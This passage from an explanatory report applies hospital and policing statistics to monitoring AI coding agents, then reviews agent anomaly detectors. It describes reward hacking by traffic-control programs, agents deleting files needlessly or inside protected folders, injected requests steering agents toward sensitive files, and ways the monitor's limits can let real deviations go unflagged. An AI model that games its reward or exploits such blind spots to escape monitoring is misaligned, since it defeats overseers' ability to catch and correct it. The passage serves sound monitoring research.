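Adjustment can even create a difference where none exists. Mohammed, Deeks and colleagues (2009), in *Evidence of methodological bias in hospital standardised mortality ratios*, imagine two hospitals with identical patients, identical care and 1,500 deaths each. One records all of its patients' other illnesses, while the other leaves many out, so its patients look healthier than they are. The model therefore predicts 1,500 deaths at the first hospital but only 743 at the second. Their mortality ratios, which are actual deaths as a percentage of predicted deaths, are 100 and 202, even though the raw death counts correctly showed no difference.

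This is the *constant risk fallacy*, the assumption that a recorded factor carries the same risk everywhere. Agent A could easily be misjudged because of it. Suppose its team fills in the "cleanup" label for only a quarter of the cleanup tasks. Then 20 percent of A's work appears to be cleanup, so its expected rate drops from 5.8 to 2.2 percent and its ratio rises from 1.03 to 2.7, even though A has done nothing differently.

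The problem can arise even if everyone fills in the form honestly. Mohammed and colleagues studied four hospitals in the English West Midlands and found that between 10 and 20 percent of emergency patients went home the same day, depending on the hospital and year. Across the four hospitals, these patients died at less than half the rate of emergency patients who stayed longer. A hospital that admits many mild cases as emergencies is therefore scored as if its patients were sicker than they are. The hospital with the lowest mortality ratio had the highest share of same-day cases in two of the three periods, and the one with the highest ratio had the lowest share in all three.

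Being an emergency patient raised the odds of death by 38 to 355 percent more than the national model allowed for, depending on the hospital and year. But poor emergency care would produce the same pattern. Mohammed and colleagues acknowledge that no statistical method can separate the explanations, so they had to look into each hospital's admission and recording practices.

It is hard to say how often this matters. *Did hospital mortality in England change from 2005 to 2010?* cites a finding that dropping other illnesses from the model moved the ratio by more than 5 points in only 16 percent of English hospital trusts. That effect is much smaller than the one in the invented example, though it still matters for the hospitals in that 16 percent.

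Mohammed and colleagues suggest identifying risky factors by asking whether the recorded value would change if the same patient went to a different hospital. Age and sex wouldn't change, but the emergency label might. For agents, the number of files in a repository passes this test, and a manager's rating of a task's difficulty probably fails it. Raw measurements are generally safer than labels. *Index Blood Tests and National Early Warning Scores within 24 Hours* adjusts for patients' blood test results because two hospitals may give the same unconscious stroke patient different diagnoses but should get about the same laboratory results. Where labels are unavoidable, a company can have a single program label every team's tasks from the text of the request.

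### Adjusting for the agent's own choices

Researchers can also adjust for too much, which Jung and colleagues call *included-variable bias*. They illustrate it with *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.*, a 1971 US Supreme Court case. The company required a high school diploma for promotion, which excluded most of its black employees, and the Court found that the requirement had little to do with job performance. A researcher who compared only employees with the same education would have seen a smaller racial gap, because she would have been treating the diploma rule as a legitimate explanation.

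Adjusting for choices the agent itself made can hide a deviation from its peers. Suppose all agents delete files in 20 percent of tasks when they rewrite a module and in 1 percent when they make a small patch. The peers rewrite in 5 percent of tasks, and one agent rewrites in half of them, although users send everyone the same requests. That agent deletes files in 10.5 percent of its tasks, and its peers do so in 1.95 percent. If the monitor adjusts for the method, the agent's expected rate is also 10.5 percent, so the ratio of its actual rate to its expected rate is 1. If the monitor adjusts only for what users requested, the ratio is 5.4. The agent may have good reasons for rewriting so often, but no one would investigate them if the monitor adjusted for the method.

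Police data show how much adjustment can change a comparison. Jung and colleagues analyzed 2.2 million New York stops from 2008 to 2011. Before adjustment, black and Hispanic people had about 1.7 times the odds of being frisked that white people had. After adjustment for everything recorded before the frisk, the ratio fell to about 1.2. But the record includes the officer's stated reasons for the stop, such as "furtive movements", which may have little to do with whether the person is armed.

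To avoid this, Jung and colleagues first used all the recorded information to estimate each person's probability of carrying a weapon, and then adjusted for that probability alone. A factor then affects the comparison only to the extent that it predicts carrying a weapon. In simulated stops with true ratios of 1.6 and 1.7, the method's estimates were very close to both, while adjusting for everything almost eliminated the gap. In the real data, the method also found disparities substantially larger than 1.2. A monitor for agents could similarly estimate from the request how much deletion a task needs, provided someone has checked a good sample of past deletions.

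Sometimes the bad adjustment is already built into the data. Police records of stops, for example, include only the people officers chose to stop. *A note on post-treatment selection in studying racial discrimination in policing* (2020) explains that if officers discriminate in choosing whom to stop, an analysis of what happened after the stop can severely underestimate the harm to minorities. Ridgeway and MacDonald's benchmark has a related gap, because an officer who stops far too many people, but in the usual proportions, would look normal. Agent logs can have the same flaw. If an agent opens the file system needlessly in hundreds of tasks, its rate of deletions will be low when divided by the number of tasks in which it opened the file system. Dividing by all the tasks it received is safer.

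A reasonable rule is to adjust for what was fixed before the agent started work, but not for what it did afterwards. The rule is less clear for agents that pick their own tasks from a queue, because their task mix is partly their own choice.

### Whether the unusual actions proved justified

An *outcome test* compares how actions turned out instead of how often they occurred. The economist Gary Becker proposed it for lending. If black borrowers repay their loans more often than white borrowers, the bank has probably held black applicants to a higher standard. For coding agents, a reviewer could check what share of each agent's deleted files engineers later had to restore. If the share is 10 percent for one agent and 1 percent for its peers, that agent seems to delete files on weaker evidence. The test works even when nobody has recorded all the differences between tasks.

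The test can mislead even when everyone applies the same threshold. *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2016) gives an example in which police search every driver who is at least 10 percent likely to be carrying contraband. White drivers are either 1 or 75 percent likely to carry it, and black drivers either 1 or 50 percent. Searches of white drivers then succeed 75 percent of the time and searches of black drivers 50 percent, so police appear to use a lower threshold for black drivers even though the threshold is the same. This problem, called *infra-marginality*, arises because the success rate is an average over everyone above the threshold and doesn't show where the threshold is.

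Two equally careful agents could have different error rates because their work differs. Suppose both delete a file only when they are at least 90 percent sure that nobody needs it. One works in a tidy repository where unused files are obvious, and 99 percent of its deletions are correct. The other works in an old repository where most candidates are doubtful, and 92 percent of its deletions are correct. The second agent makes eight times as many mistakes per deletion, though both are equally cautious.

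*A simple, statistically robust test of discrimination* (Gaebler and Goel, 2025) proposes combining the two kinds of evidence. Applied to agents, this means we would suspect an agent of using a lower standard only if it deletes files more often than its peers *and* its deletions prove justified less often. Gaebler and Goel proved that the conclusion is correct when both signs agree, provided that one group's share of the cases rises or falls steadily with risk. They then examined 2.8 million police stops by 56 California agencies. The ordinary outcome test suggested discrimination against white people in a third of the agencies, while the combined test found consistent evidence of discrimination against black and Hispanic people.

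The guarantee depends on that condition, which can fail when one group's cases are much easier to judge than the other's. Simoiu and colleagues constructed such a case, in which both signs agree but are wrong. Cases from a tidy repository and a messy one might well differ that much in difficulty. Outcome tests measure whether an action was useful, not whether the agent had permission. An agent that deletes a useless file from a protected folder has still misbehaved.

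### Giving every agent the same task

All these corrections are meant to adjust for differences in the agents' work. A company can avoid most of this problem by giving its agents identical tasks. Economists use a similar method to detect discrimination in hiring, sending employers fictitious applications under names that suggest different races. These experiments usually measure discrimination across a whole market. *Audits as Evidence* (Kline and Walters, 2019) examines whether they can also identify individual employers that discriminate.

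Kline and Walters fitted a model to an earlier experiment with four applications per job. In this model, about 17 percent of jobs discriminate against black applicants, and those that do discriminate severely. Even so, if a job calls back both white applicants and neither black one, the probability that it discriminates is only 62 percent, because callbacks are rare and partly a matter of luck. Kline and Walters then calculated what would happen if an auditor accused only employers with a probability of at least 80 percent:

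| Applications per job | Discriminating jobs detected | Other jobs falsely accused |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Almost none | Almost none |
| 10, half from each race | About 7.5% | Under 0.2% |
| 10, with the most revealing mix | About 10% | Under 0.2% |

The most informative mix of applications is five strong ones from black applicants and five weak ones from white applicants. With ten evenly split applications to each of 1,000 jobs, the auditor would catch about 13 of the 170 employers that discriminate and wrongly accuse fewer than two of the others. The accusations would be fairly reliable, but the lack of one would be very weak evidence that an employer doesn't discriminate. These figures come from a model, not a trial with real accusations, and Kline and Walters note that other models could also explain the data.

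The auditor's main limitation is the small number of applications. A company can run the same task on its own agents hundreds of times, resetting the files after each run, and pay only for computing time. Detecting rare behavior still takes many runs. If peers are known to delete files in 1 percent of runs and an agent does so in 2 percent, a tester needs roughly 1,000 runs to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level. The tasks must also resemble real work closely enough that the agent behaves as it normally would, and they must include a protected folder to test whether the agent respects one.

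If several agents have the same tools and permissions, a company can also assign its real tasks to them at random. Over enough tasks, each agent gets about the same mix of work, even in ways that nobody thought to record, so their deletion rates can be compared fairly without adjustment.

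## Setting the expected spread and the alarm threshold

Adjusting for the work assigned gives each agent a fair expected value. To turn the remaining difference into a standard score, a monitoring team also needs to know the spread, which is how far ordinary agents typically differ from their expected values. It then has to decide how high a score must be to raise a flag. The spread is harder to get right than the threshold, and a team that underestimates it will flag many agents that did nothing wrong.

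### Funnel plots

Hospital statisticians often draw the comparison as a *funnel plot*, a chart with one dot for each hospital or doctor. *Detecting and Visualizing Outliers in Provider Profiling Using Funnel Plots* lists its four components. For agents, the vertical axis would show the indicator, such as the share of sessions in which an agent deletes files. A horizontal line marks the target, which is the peer average or an external goal. The horizontal axis shows the precision of each dot, usually the number of sessions behind it. Finally, two curves mark the *control limits*, the values beyond which an agent counts as unusual:

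control limits = p ± k × √(p(1 − p) / n)

Here p is the target rate, n is the agent's number of sessions, and the square root is the standard deviation expected from chance alone. The analyst chooses k, and most funnel plots use k = 2 for a warning and k = 3 ("three sigma") for an alarm, as English clinical audits do.

The limits narrow as n grows, which gives the chart its funnel shape. With a target of 2 percent and k = 3, the upper limit is 6.2 percent for an agent with 100 sessions and 2.6 percent for one with 5,000. An agent that deletes files in 4 percent of its sessions is therefore within the limits after 100 sessions but far above them after 5,000.

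A ranking does not account for size. Goldstein and Spiegelhalter (1996), in *League Tables and Their Limitations*, warned that adjusting a league table of schools or hospitals for their intake does not fix many of its faults, because the uncertainty in each figure limits how precisely anyone can compare institutions.

Suppose a company has 400 agents with 500 sessions each, and the average agent deletes files in 2 percent of its sessions. If agents differed only by chance, each would have 10 such sessions on average, with a standard deviation of √(500 × 0.02 × 0.98) = 3.13. The upper three-sigma limit is 10 + 3 × 3.13 = 19.4, so the monitor flags any agent with 20 or more.

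### False alarms from chance alone

If counts followed a bell curve, about 1 ordinary agent in 740 would exceed the upper three-sigma limit, or an average of half an agent in every 400. For the counts in this example, the true figure is about 1 in 320, or slightly more than one agent in every 400, because counts of rare events can't fall below zero and so have a longer tail on the high side. The error grows with fewer sessions per agent. If each agent had only 25 sessions, the limit would be 2.6, and about five ordinary agents would exceed it.

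In *The probability of being identified as an outlier*, Seaton and Manktelow (2012) calculated the probability of such errors for three common ways of drawing limits around a mortality ratio. The table gives the median chance that an ordinary hospital exceeds the upper limit when expected deaths are between 1 and 50.

| Method | Upper 95% limit (should be 2.5%) | Upper 99.8% limit (should be 0.1%) |
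|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | 3.0% | 0.21% |
| "Exact" confidence interval | 1.2% | 0.02% |
| Prediction interval | 2.0% | 0.07% |

The "exact" interval does badly because it is a confidence interval, which estimates the unknown rate behind an observed count. A control limit has to predict the next count from a known rate, so Seaton and Manktelow recommend prediction intervals. Even those can't match the intended alarm rate exactly, since counts are whole numbers. With 10 expected deaths, the chance of more than 16 is 2.7 percent and the chance of more than 17 is 1.4 percent, so no limit gives exactly 2.5 percent. With thousands of expected deaths, the three methods give nearly the same limits.

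For 400 agents, these errors amount to a few flags more or less. A wrong assumption about the spread can do much more damage.

### More spread than chance

The limits so far assume that all agents have the same true rate and differ only by luck. In practice the figures usually vary more than luck alone would produce, which statisticians call *overdispersion*.

Suppose the true rates of the 400 agents differ for harmless reasons, with a standard deviation of one percentage point. For instance, one agent works in a repository that fills up with temporary files, and the logs don't record this. Over 500 sessions, one percentage point is 5 sessions. Variances add, so the total variance is 3.13² + 5² = 34.8 and the standard deviation is 5.9. The proper three-sigma limit is then 10 + 3 × 5.9 = 27.7.

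The old limit of 19.4 is only 1.6 of these standard deviations above the average. If the distribution is roughly bell-shaped, the monitor flags about 22 innocent agents, compared with about one if chance were the only source of variation.

Collecting more data makes this worse. With 5,000 sessions per agent, chance adds almost no variation to the figures, but the harmless differences between agents remain. The limit based on chance alone falls to 2.6 percent, and about 112 of the 400 agents exceed it.

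Spiegelhalter, Sherlaw-Johnson and colleagues (2012), in *Statistical methods for healthcare regulation*, describe the methods that they developed for England's hospital regulator. They list four sources of overdispersion:

- Large samples make trivial differences statistically significant.
- Some indicators mainly reflect an institution's policy choices.
- The adjustment for patients' risk may be badly inadequate.
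- The quality of care may really differ.

In the discussion printed with their paper, Woody Caan, a former health service manager, adds that events are often not independent. On what Caan calls a "nightmare shift", one violent incident on a ward sets off several more. An agent might similarly hit a broken cleanup script and retry the same deletion in session after session. Nobody can tell from the amount of overdispersion alone which of these causes is at work.

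### Two ways to widen the limits

Spiegelhalter and colleagues describe two corrections. The *multiplicative* correction assumes that the formula understates every agent's standard deviation by the same factor. To estimate that factor, the analyst calculates each agent's ordinary standard score z and averages the squares:

φ = (sum of z²) / (number of agents)

adjusted z = z / √φ

If the variation is due only to chance, φ is about 1. In the example, φ is 34.8 / 9.8 = 3.6, so the standard deviation grows by a factor of √3.6 = 1.9, from 3.1 to 5.9.

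The *additive* correction assumes that each agent has its own true rate and that these rates vary around the average with a variance of τ²:

adjusted z = (observed − expected) / √(s² + τ²)

Here s is the standard deviation due to chance. If all agents have equally many sessions, τ² is roughly the variance of the observed rates minus the variance that chance would produce. Otherwise the usual estimate, with I agents and w = 1/s² for each, is:

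τ² = (sum of z² − (I − 1)) / (sum of w − sum of w² / sum of w)

When it comes out negative, the analyst sets it to zero.

The two corrections agree for agents of equal size but differ for the smallest and largest. These are the upper three-sigma limits for the example's 2 percent average, with φ and τ as estimated from agents with 500 sessions:

| Sessions | Chance only | Multiplicative | Additive |
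|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6.2% | 9.9% | 7.2% |
| 500 | 3.9% | 5.5% | 5.5% |
| 5,000 | 2.6% | 3.1% | 5.1% |

Under the additive correction, the funnel stops narrowing because more data doesn't remove real differences between agents. Spiegelhalter and colleagues generally recommend the additive correction, since hospital funnels commonly stop narrowing too. The choice of correction can change whether an institution falls outside the limits. For emergency deaths in one quarter of 2006, the multiplicative correction doubled the width of the limits, and the Mid Staffordshire hospital trust fell inside them. The trust stayed outside under the additive correction, and the regulator later found sustained excess mortality there.

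A problem with both corrections is that the worst agents help to set the limits. Suppose 395 of the 400 agents differ only by chance and five are badly out of control, with 100 deletion sessions each instead of 10. Those five raise φ from 1 to about 11. This raises the limit from 19.4 to 41.6, so a sixth agent with 40 sessions, four times the normal count, goes unnoticed.

The usual remedy is *Winsorizing*. The analyst ranks the scores and replaces the most extreme ones, say the top and bottom 10 percent, with the value at the nearer cutoff before calculating φ or τ². In the example this lowers φ to about 0.7, so no correction applies and the limit stays at 19.4. But it fails if well over 10 percent of agents share a fault, because some of their scores remain in the estimate.

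A lopsided spread also causes false alarms. If the agents' true rates follow a gamma distribution, which has a long upper tail, about four innocent agents exceed even the corrected limit of 27.7. Spiegelhalter and colleagues reduce such errors by taking square roots of the counts before scoring them. An agent with 20 events where 10 were expected then scores 2.6 instead of 3.2.

### An audit of heart surgery

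The corrections changed the results substantially in a real audit. Pavlou, Ambler and colleagues (2023), in *Outlier identification and monitoring of institutional or clinician performance*, compared deaths after heart surgery at 41 hospitals in England and Wales, using about 97,000 operations over three years. Even after they adjusted for each patient's risk with a well-calibrated model, φ was 4.39, which means the hospitals' scores were about twice as spread out as chance would make them.

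With chance-only limits, several hospitals were outliers. After the multiplicative correction only two remained, one with high mortality and one with low.

Pavlou and colleagues then tried two models that include differences between hospitals from the start, as the additive correction does. Both flagged the low-mortality hospital, and one also flagged another hospital with low mortality. Neither flagged the high-mortality hospital, the only one that had looked dangerous after correction. In a second audit, of 88 hospitals that open blocked heart arteries, the three methods together identified seven outliers but agreed on only two. The methods produced very similar scores, and they disagreed because some hospitals were close to a limit. A monitoring team should expect the same with agents and treat a score of 2.9 much like one of 3.1.

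### Reliability and shrinkage

Even with well-drawn limits, any one agent's figure is partly luck. In *The Unreliability of Individual Physician "Report Cards"*, Hofer, Hayward and colleagues (1999) measured how much of doctors' figures is luck. They scored 232 doctors at three sites on hospital stays, office visits, laboratory costs and blood sugar control among their 3,642 patients with type 2 diabetes. After detailed adjustment for the patients' health and circumstances, differences between doctors explained at most 4 percent of the variation between patients on any measure.

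A doctor's average over many patients is steadier than a single patient's result. Its *reliability* is the share of the variation in doctors' scores that reflects real differences between them:

reliability = n × r / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Here n is the number of patients and r is the share of patient-level variation due to the doctor. With r = 0.04 and 16 patients, the average in the study, reliability is 0.40, so 60 percent of the variation in doctors' scores is noise. None of the four measures was appreciably more reliable. Reaching 0.80, which many consider the minimum for decisions about individuals, takes about 100 diabetic patients per doctor. At the site with complete records, none of the more than 250 primary care doctors had more than 85 diabetic patients.

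Hofer and colleagues also simulated an easy way to cheat. They took the 10% of doctors with the worst blood sugar scores in 1991 and replaced each doctor's worst one to three patients with average ones. Most of these doctors' scores improved sharply in 1992, even after detailed adjustment for patients' health. About half of the improvement would have happened anyway through *regression to the mean*, because an extremely bad score usually reflects some bad luck that seldom repeats. Likewise, if an engineer rewrites a flagged agent's instructions and its score improves the next month, some of that improvement may have happened anyway.

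Agents can produce far more data than doctors. In the example, 25 of the 34.8 units of variance reflect real differences, so reliability is 0.72 after 500 sessions and reaches 0.80 after about 780. A busy agent might run that many within days. But a reliable score only shows that an agent's difference from its peers is stable. All the real differences in this example are harmless by construction, so every flag would be wrong even at a reliability of 0.99.

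Low reliability calls for *shrinkage*, which means moving each agent's figure toward the average in proportion to how much of it is probably luck. As in the earlier formula for new agents, the agent's own record gets a weight of n / (n + k). Here k is calculated from the data by dividing the chance variance of a single session by the variance between agents, which gives about 195 in the example. If two agents both delete files in 6 percent of their sessions, the one with 500 sessions gets a weight of 0.72 and a shrunken estimate of 4.9 percent, while the one with 50 sessions gets a weight of 0.20 and an estimate of 2.8 percent. Shrinkage gives better estimates on average, but it can also make a real outlier look milder than it is.

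Using raw scores, Hofer and colleagues estimated that the insurer running one of their study sites could save $113 a year per diabetic patient if doctors at the 90th percentile for ordering laboratory tests behaved like those at the 10th. After shrinkage, the estimate fell to about $40.

Shrunken estimates are easy to misuse for flagging. Jones and Spiegelhalter (2011), in *The Identification of "Unusual" Health-Care Providers From a Hierarchical Model*, criticize several published studies in which a provider counted as unusual if its shrunken rate was very probably above average. With enough data, this test flags every above-average provider, which is half of them. Jones and Spiegelhalter tried it on infection rates at 163 English hospital trusts, where real differences made up 87 percent of the variance for a trust of typical size. The resulting limits were almost identical to limits that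 allow only for chance, and they flagged a great many trusts. A test of whether a trust lay outside the spread of its peers flagged very few. Applied to agents, the first test would accuse an agent of misbehavior just because we are confident that it deletes more than average.

### Many agents and many indicators

A monitor that tests 400 agents on five indicators makes 2,000 comparisons each time it runs. If every agent is ordinary and the limits are correct, about 46 scores will still exceed the upper two-sigma limit and about three will exceed the three-sigma limit. HealthGrades, a company that rates American hospitals, gave its lowest rating to 10 to 15 percent of them, using limits that 5 percent of hospitals would fall outside by chance. Spiegelhalter and colleagues infer that between a third and a half of these ratings were false positives.

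The strictest solution, the *Bonferroni correction*, divides the acceptable error rate by the number of tests. Keeping the chance of even one false flag at 5 percent across the 2,000 tests means limiting each test's error rate to 0.0025 percent. That puts the threshold at about four standard deviations, which many real outliers would not reach.

Limiting the false discovery rate, as Ridgeway and MacDonald did for police officers, is less severe because it allows a small share of the flags to be mistaken. In the standard procedure, the analyst computes a p-value for each score, which is the probability that an ordinary agent would score at least that high, and sorts the p-values from smallest to largest. For a rate of 10 percent over 2,000 tests, the smallest must be below 0.00005, the second below 0.0001, and the fortieth below 0.002. The analyst finds the largest p-value that is below its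 limit, then flags that score and every score with a smaller p-value.

The cutoff therefore depends on the other agents' scores, and an agent can be flagged because several of its peers got worse. England's hospital regulator had about 160 hospital trusts and 1,200 patient groups, which could mean watching around 200,000 series. Spiegelhalter and colleagues found that keeping false positives below 10 percent generally led to a cutoff near p = 0.001. They fixed the cutoff there because one that moves with the data is hard to justify to the public.

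Ian Hunt, another participant in the printed discussion, objects that the chance of detecting a real problem typically falls steeply as the number of tests grows. Hunt suggests merging related indicators and dropping those unlikely to reveal anything serious, and Spiegelhalter and colleagues agree that more merging would be appropriate. A company should probably merge and drop indicators before tuning its statistics. Shrinkage does not remove the problem of multiple testing, although some researchers have proposed that it does. Jones and Spiegelhalter accept that an analyst who only describes each provider's rate might ignore multiple testing, but argue that anyone who names particular providers as unusual has to account for it.

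A "false discovery" here is a flag on an agent that fits the normal spread, so a flag on an agent with a strange but harmless assignment counts as a true discovery. A 10 percent false discovery rate therefore doesn't mean that 90 percent of flagged agents misbehaved. That share also depends on how common misbehavior is.

### Small deviations that persist

A control limit applied to each week separately misses an agent that is slightly too high every week. A *cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart* adds up the evidence over time. Each week the monitor updates a running total C:

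new C = the larger of 0 and (old C + δ × (z − δ/2))

Here z is the week's standard score and δ is the size of the shift the monitor is meant to detect. The added term is the logarithm of a likelihood ratio, which compares how well a shift of δ and no shift explain the week's score. Because the total can't fall below zero, a long quiet period doesn't build up a negative total that would later hide a problem.

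The English hospital system set δ to 2, and common thresholds are 3 for an alert and 5 for an alarm. An agent that scores 1.5 every week never crosses a two-sigma limit, but each week adds 2 × (1.5 − 1) = 1 to its total, so it reaches the alert threshold in the third week and the alarm threshold in the fifth. By then, its recent scores are about 150 times as likely under a shift as under chance. That ratio overstates the evidence because the chart always starts counting at the point most favorable to an alarm. An agent whose scores vary only by chance triggers a false alarm about every 750 weeks, so 400 such agents produce roughly one every two weeks.

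The choice of δ determines which deviations the chart can detect. With δ = 2, a sudden score of 3.5 triggers an alarm at once, but an agent that scores 0.9 every week never registers. With δ = 1, that agent adds 0.4 each week and triggers an alarm in the thirteenth, but the sudden score of 3.5 takes two weeks to trigger one.

The monitor can calculate z against an agent's own past, against the average of its peers, or against a "just tolerable" level, such as two between-agent standard deviations above that average. Spiegelhalter and colleagues applied all three to stroke deaths at Mid Staffordshire over 12 quarters. Deaths were as expected at first and then rose. The charts based on the trust's own past and on its peers both gave an alert in the tenth quarter and an alarm in the twelfth.

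### Whether wide limits excuse bad practice

Correcting for overdispersion treats the existing spread as normal, though some of it may come from bad practice. The statistician Sheila Bird raised this objection when Spiegelhalter and colleagues presented their methods. She argued that a regulator should try to reduce overdispersion, whereas the English regulator had accepted it as a nuisance. When doctors in one specialty monitor themselves, she said, variation typically shrinks over time because good methods spread, and she asked whether it had also shrunk under the regulator. Spiegelhalter and colleagues agreed that the question was important but left it to further research.

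*Using funnel plots in public health surveillance* calls statistical correction a last resort. Many dots outside the funnel are a sign that analysts don't fully understand what produces the figures. They should look for the missing factors before widening the limits, because wider limits remove that sign from the chart.

A study of Dutch intensive care units shows that limits can hide real differences. In *Mortality differences between ICUs that are regarded as 'in control'*, Termorshuizen, Brinkman and colleagues (2026) calculated a standardized mortality ratio for each unit and year, using about 760,000 admissions to 88 units from 2013 to 2023. Only four of the 877 ratios were above the wide limits, which were set at three sigma with a correction for overdispersion. The researchers then asked whether the units inside the limits were alike.

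They used the *median odds ratio*, which compares two patients with the same predicted risk at two randomly chosen units by dividing the higher odds of death by the lower. If the units were all alike, the ratio would be 1. The median was 1.13 among results inside the narrow two-sigma limits and 1.20 among those inside the wide limits. For a patient with a 12 percent risk at the better unit, these ratios mean a risk of about 13.3 or 14.1 percent at the worse one. Some units had high results year after year without ever crossing the wide limits.

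The study doesn't establish that these units gave poor care. The model of patients' risk omits some relevant facts, such as the location and extent of a stroke, and Termorshuizen and colleagues didn't investigate why the units differed. But the differences were too consistent to be luck, and someone reading a funnel plot in the usual way would have dismissed them.

Wide limits miss real misbehavior in agents too. Suppose one of the 400 agents starts deleting files in 4 percent of its sessions, twice the average, without good reason. Over 500 sessions, the chance-only limit of 19.4 flags it about half the time, and the corrected limit of 27.7 flags it about one time in twenty.

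One argument for the correction is that narrow limits don't solve this problem either. They would catch that agent half the time but also flag about 22 innocent ones, and they would flag more innocent agents as the company collected more data. Jones and Spiegelhalter point out that risk adjustment is never perfect, so there is always some spread that can't fairly be held against an individual.

Bird's objection is strongest against limits that widen automatically. If agents become more erratic from month to month, a monitor that re-estimates τ each time will keep flagging about the same number of them. Pavlou and colleagues mention the alternative of fixing the tolerable variation from past data or expert judgment and publishing it before the analysis. Suppose the company in the example decides that harmless differences between agents should have a standard deviation of no more than half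 a percentage point, although the measured figure is a full point. The limit is then 22 sessions, and about eight agents exceed it. Engineers can investigate these agents, and if they find a harmless cause, such as repositories full of temporary files, they can add it to the adjustment for task mix. The company can also chart τ itself from month to month to see whether the agents as a group are becoming more erratic, even when no single one stands out.

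## How anomaly detectors for AI agents perform in tests

Several research groups have built detectors for unusual agent behavior and tested them on runs already known to be normal or bad. Most of these detectors compare each run with a sample of trusted runs, not with a peer group. The *detection rate* is the share of bad runs that a detector flags, and the *false-positive rate* is the share of normal runs that it flags. Researchers often also report *precision*, the share of flags that are correct. Unlike the two rates, precision depends on the proportion of bad runs in the test.

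### Distance from a trusted program

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, tested an early version of the idea on programs that control simulated traffic and pandemic restrictions. They were looking for *reward hacking*, in which a program scores well on the measure used to train it but defeats the purpose of that measure. In one simulation, the measure was average speed when it should have been commuting time. The larger programs learned to halt the self-driving cars they controlled before those cars merged onto the main road. This raised the average speed by letting other traffic move faster, but it left the passengers in the halted cars stranded.

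To detect such programs without knowing the true goal, Pan and colleagues compared them with a smaller program that people had checked and found acceptable. At regular intervals in each run, they measured the distance between the probabilities that the unknown program gave to each action and those that the trusted program would have given in the same situation. The anomaly score was the average or the range of these distances over the run. Because the two programs are compared in the same situations, the score needs no adjustment for task mix.

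The test covered 74 programs, 38 of them problematic. Pan and colleagues measured success by the AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a random problematic case a higher score than a random acceptable one. Guessing gives 50 percent. A detector based on the average distance scored 89 percent on one traffic task but 45 percent on the pandemic task. A detector based on the range scored 88 percent on the pandemic task but 57 percent on another traffic task.

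Each of the three detectors in the test scored below 60 percent in at least one case, and someone who doesn't yet know which programs are hacking can't tell which detector to trust. The test also left out programs whose status was ambiguous, which are probably the hardest to judge. The trusted program's performance was only acceptable, so a program that controlled traffic much better might also look anomalous.

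### Modeling the sequence of tool calls

Liu, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *TraceAegis*, describe a detector that needs only the log of an agent's tool calls. One of their test agents directs patients to hospital departments. TraceAegis learns from the agent's normal runs in three steps:

1. It sorts the tools into levels according to how early they appear. This agent looks up symptom keywords, then asks for recommended departments, then fetches a checklist from each department. Tools on the same level may run in any order.
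2. It splits each run into chains with one tool per level. A run that ends with orthopedics and psychiatry becomes two chains.
3. A language model summarizes when each chain normally occurs, for instance that patients with knee or arm pain go to orthopedics.

TraceAegis flags a new run if it contains a chain that never occurred in the normal runs. If all the chains did occur there, a language model checks whether the conditions fit, so TraceAegis also flags a run that sends a patient with back pain to psychiatry.

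The second test agent files purchase requests. For each agent, Liu, Ruan and colleagues collected 1,300 normal runs and created 300 abnormal ones. In half of the abnormal runs, a malicious request or tampered tool response leads the agent into an unfamiliar sequence, such as searching the disk for sensitive files. The other half follow a familiar sequence with the wrong content, such as sending a supplier audit to the equipment division instead of the services division.

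For comparison, the five language models used inside TraceAegis also judged the runs directly. The table shows results for three of them. The false-positive rates are calculated from the published scores, which are consistent with a test set of 300 normal and 300 abnormal runs.

| Model and agent | Detected, asked directly | Detected, TraceAegis | False positives, asked directly | False positives, TraceAegis |
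|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B, clinic | 78% | 97% | 2% | 8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, purchasing | 49% | 93% | 2% | 6% |
| DeepSeek-V3, clinic | 78% | 96% | 5% | 3% |
| DeepSeek-V3, purchasing | 76% | 93% | 4% | 7% |
| Gemma-3-27B, clinic | 76% | 93% | 52% | 36% |
| Gemma-3-27B, purchasing | 35% | 71% | 1% | 22% |

TraceAegis detected more abnormal runs than the models did when asked directly, across all five models and both agents. The gap was especially wide for purchase requests that followed a familiar sequence but had the wrong content. GPT-OSS-120B caught 13 of these 150 runs when asked directly and 130 as part of TraceAegis. Normal runs reveal company conventions, such as which division handles a supplier audit, but a model that sees a single run lacks this information unless it is provided. The published prompts cover only TraceAegis's steps, so it isn't clear what information the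 models had when asked directly. A model given a written list of which division buys what might do just as well as TraceAegis.

With GPT-OSS-120B, TraceAegis would wrongly flag about 770 of every 10,000 normal clinic runs, while the same model judging the runs directly would wrongly flag about 200. If nearly all runs are normal, a company might reasonably prefer the direct judge, even though it misses more abnormal runs.

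Liu, Ruan and colleagues also tested TraceAegis at a technology company, on an agent that looks for software vulnerabilities. The company's testers made the agent write its report before checking the code's behavior, or replaced a link to code with a script that opened an outside connection. TraceAegis flagged 132 of 140 altered sequences. This is the most realistic of their tests, but they give no false-positive rate for it.

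### Training on normal and altered runs

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026, *TrajAD*) trained a language model on runs labeled normal or anomalous. The normal runs are expert solutions to 13 kinds of task, including mathematics, programming and web browsing. To make an anomalous run, they changed one step of a normal run and had a language model write the remaining steps to fit the change. About a third of the changes make the task fail through bad reasoning or a wrong tool call. Another third add useless steps, such as loops. The rest make the agent carry on when the task is impossible or already finished. The full dataset has 63,484 runs, exactly half of them anomalous. They used a tenth of the dataset as the test set.

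TrajAD detected 82 percent of the anomalies with a precision of 83 percent. If these figures refer to the anomalous class, it wrongly flagged about 17 percent of normal runs. Among the general language models tested for comparison, which had no special training for the task, Qwen3-4B did best. It detected 69 percent of the anomalies with a precision of 79 percent. Liu, Zhang and colleagues had made TrajAD from this same model. The difference was much larger when the models had to find the first faulty step and identify the fault. TrajAD did this in 54 percent of cases, and no other model did it in more than about 9 percent.

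Training clearly helped a small model, but none of the comparison models had more than 8 billion parameters, so we can't tell how well a leading model would judge the same runs. Many of the anomalies also aren't misbehavior in the sense used here. For example, an agent that cleans the same object twice wastes time but may not break any rule.

TrajAD may also have partly learned to spot anomalies by the style of the language model that helped make them. That model wrote everything after the changed step in each anomalous run, while normal runs came from the original collection. Recognizing its style would also help TrajAD find the changed step.

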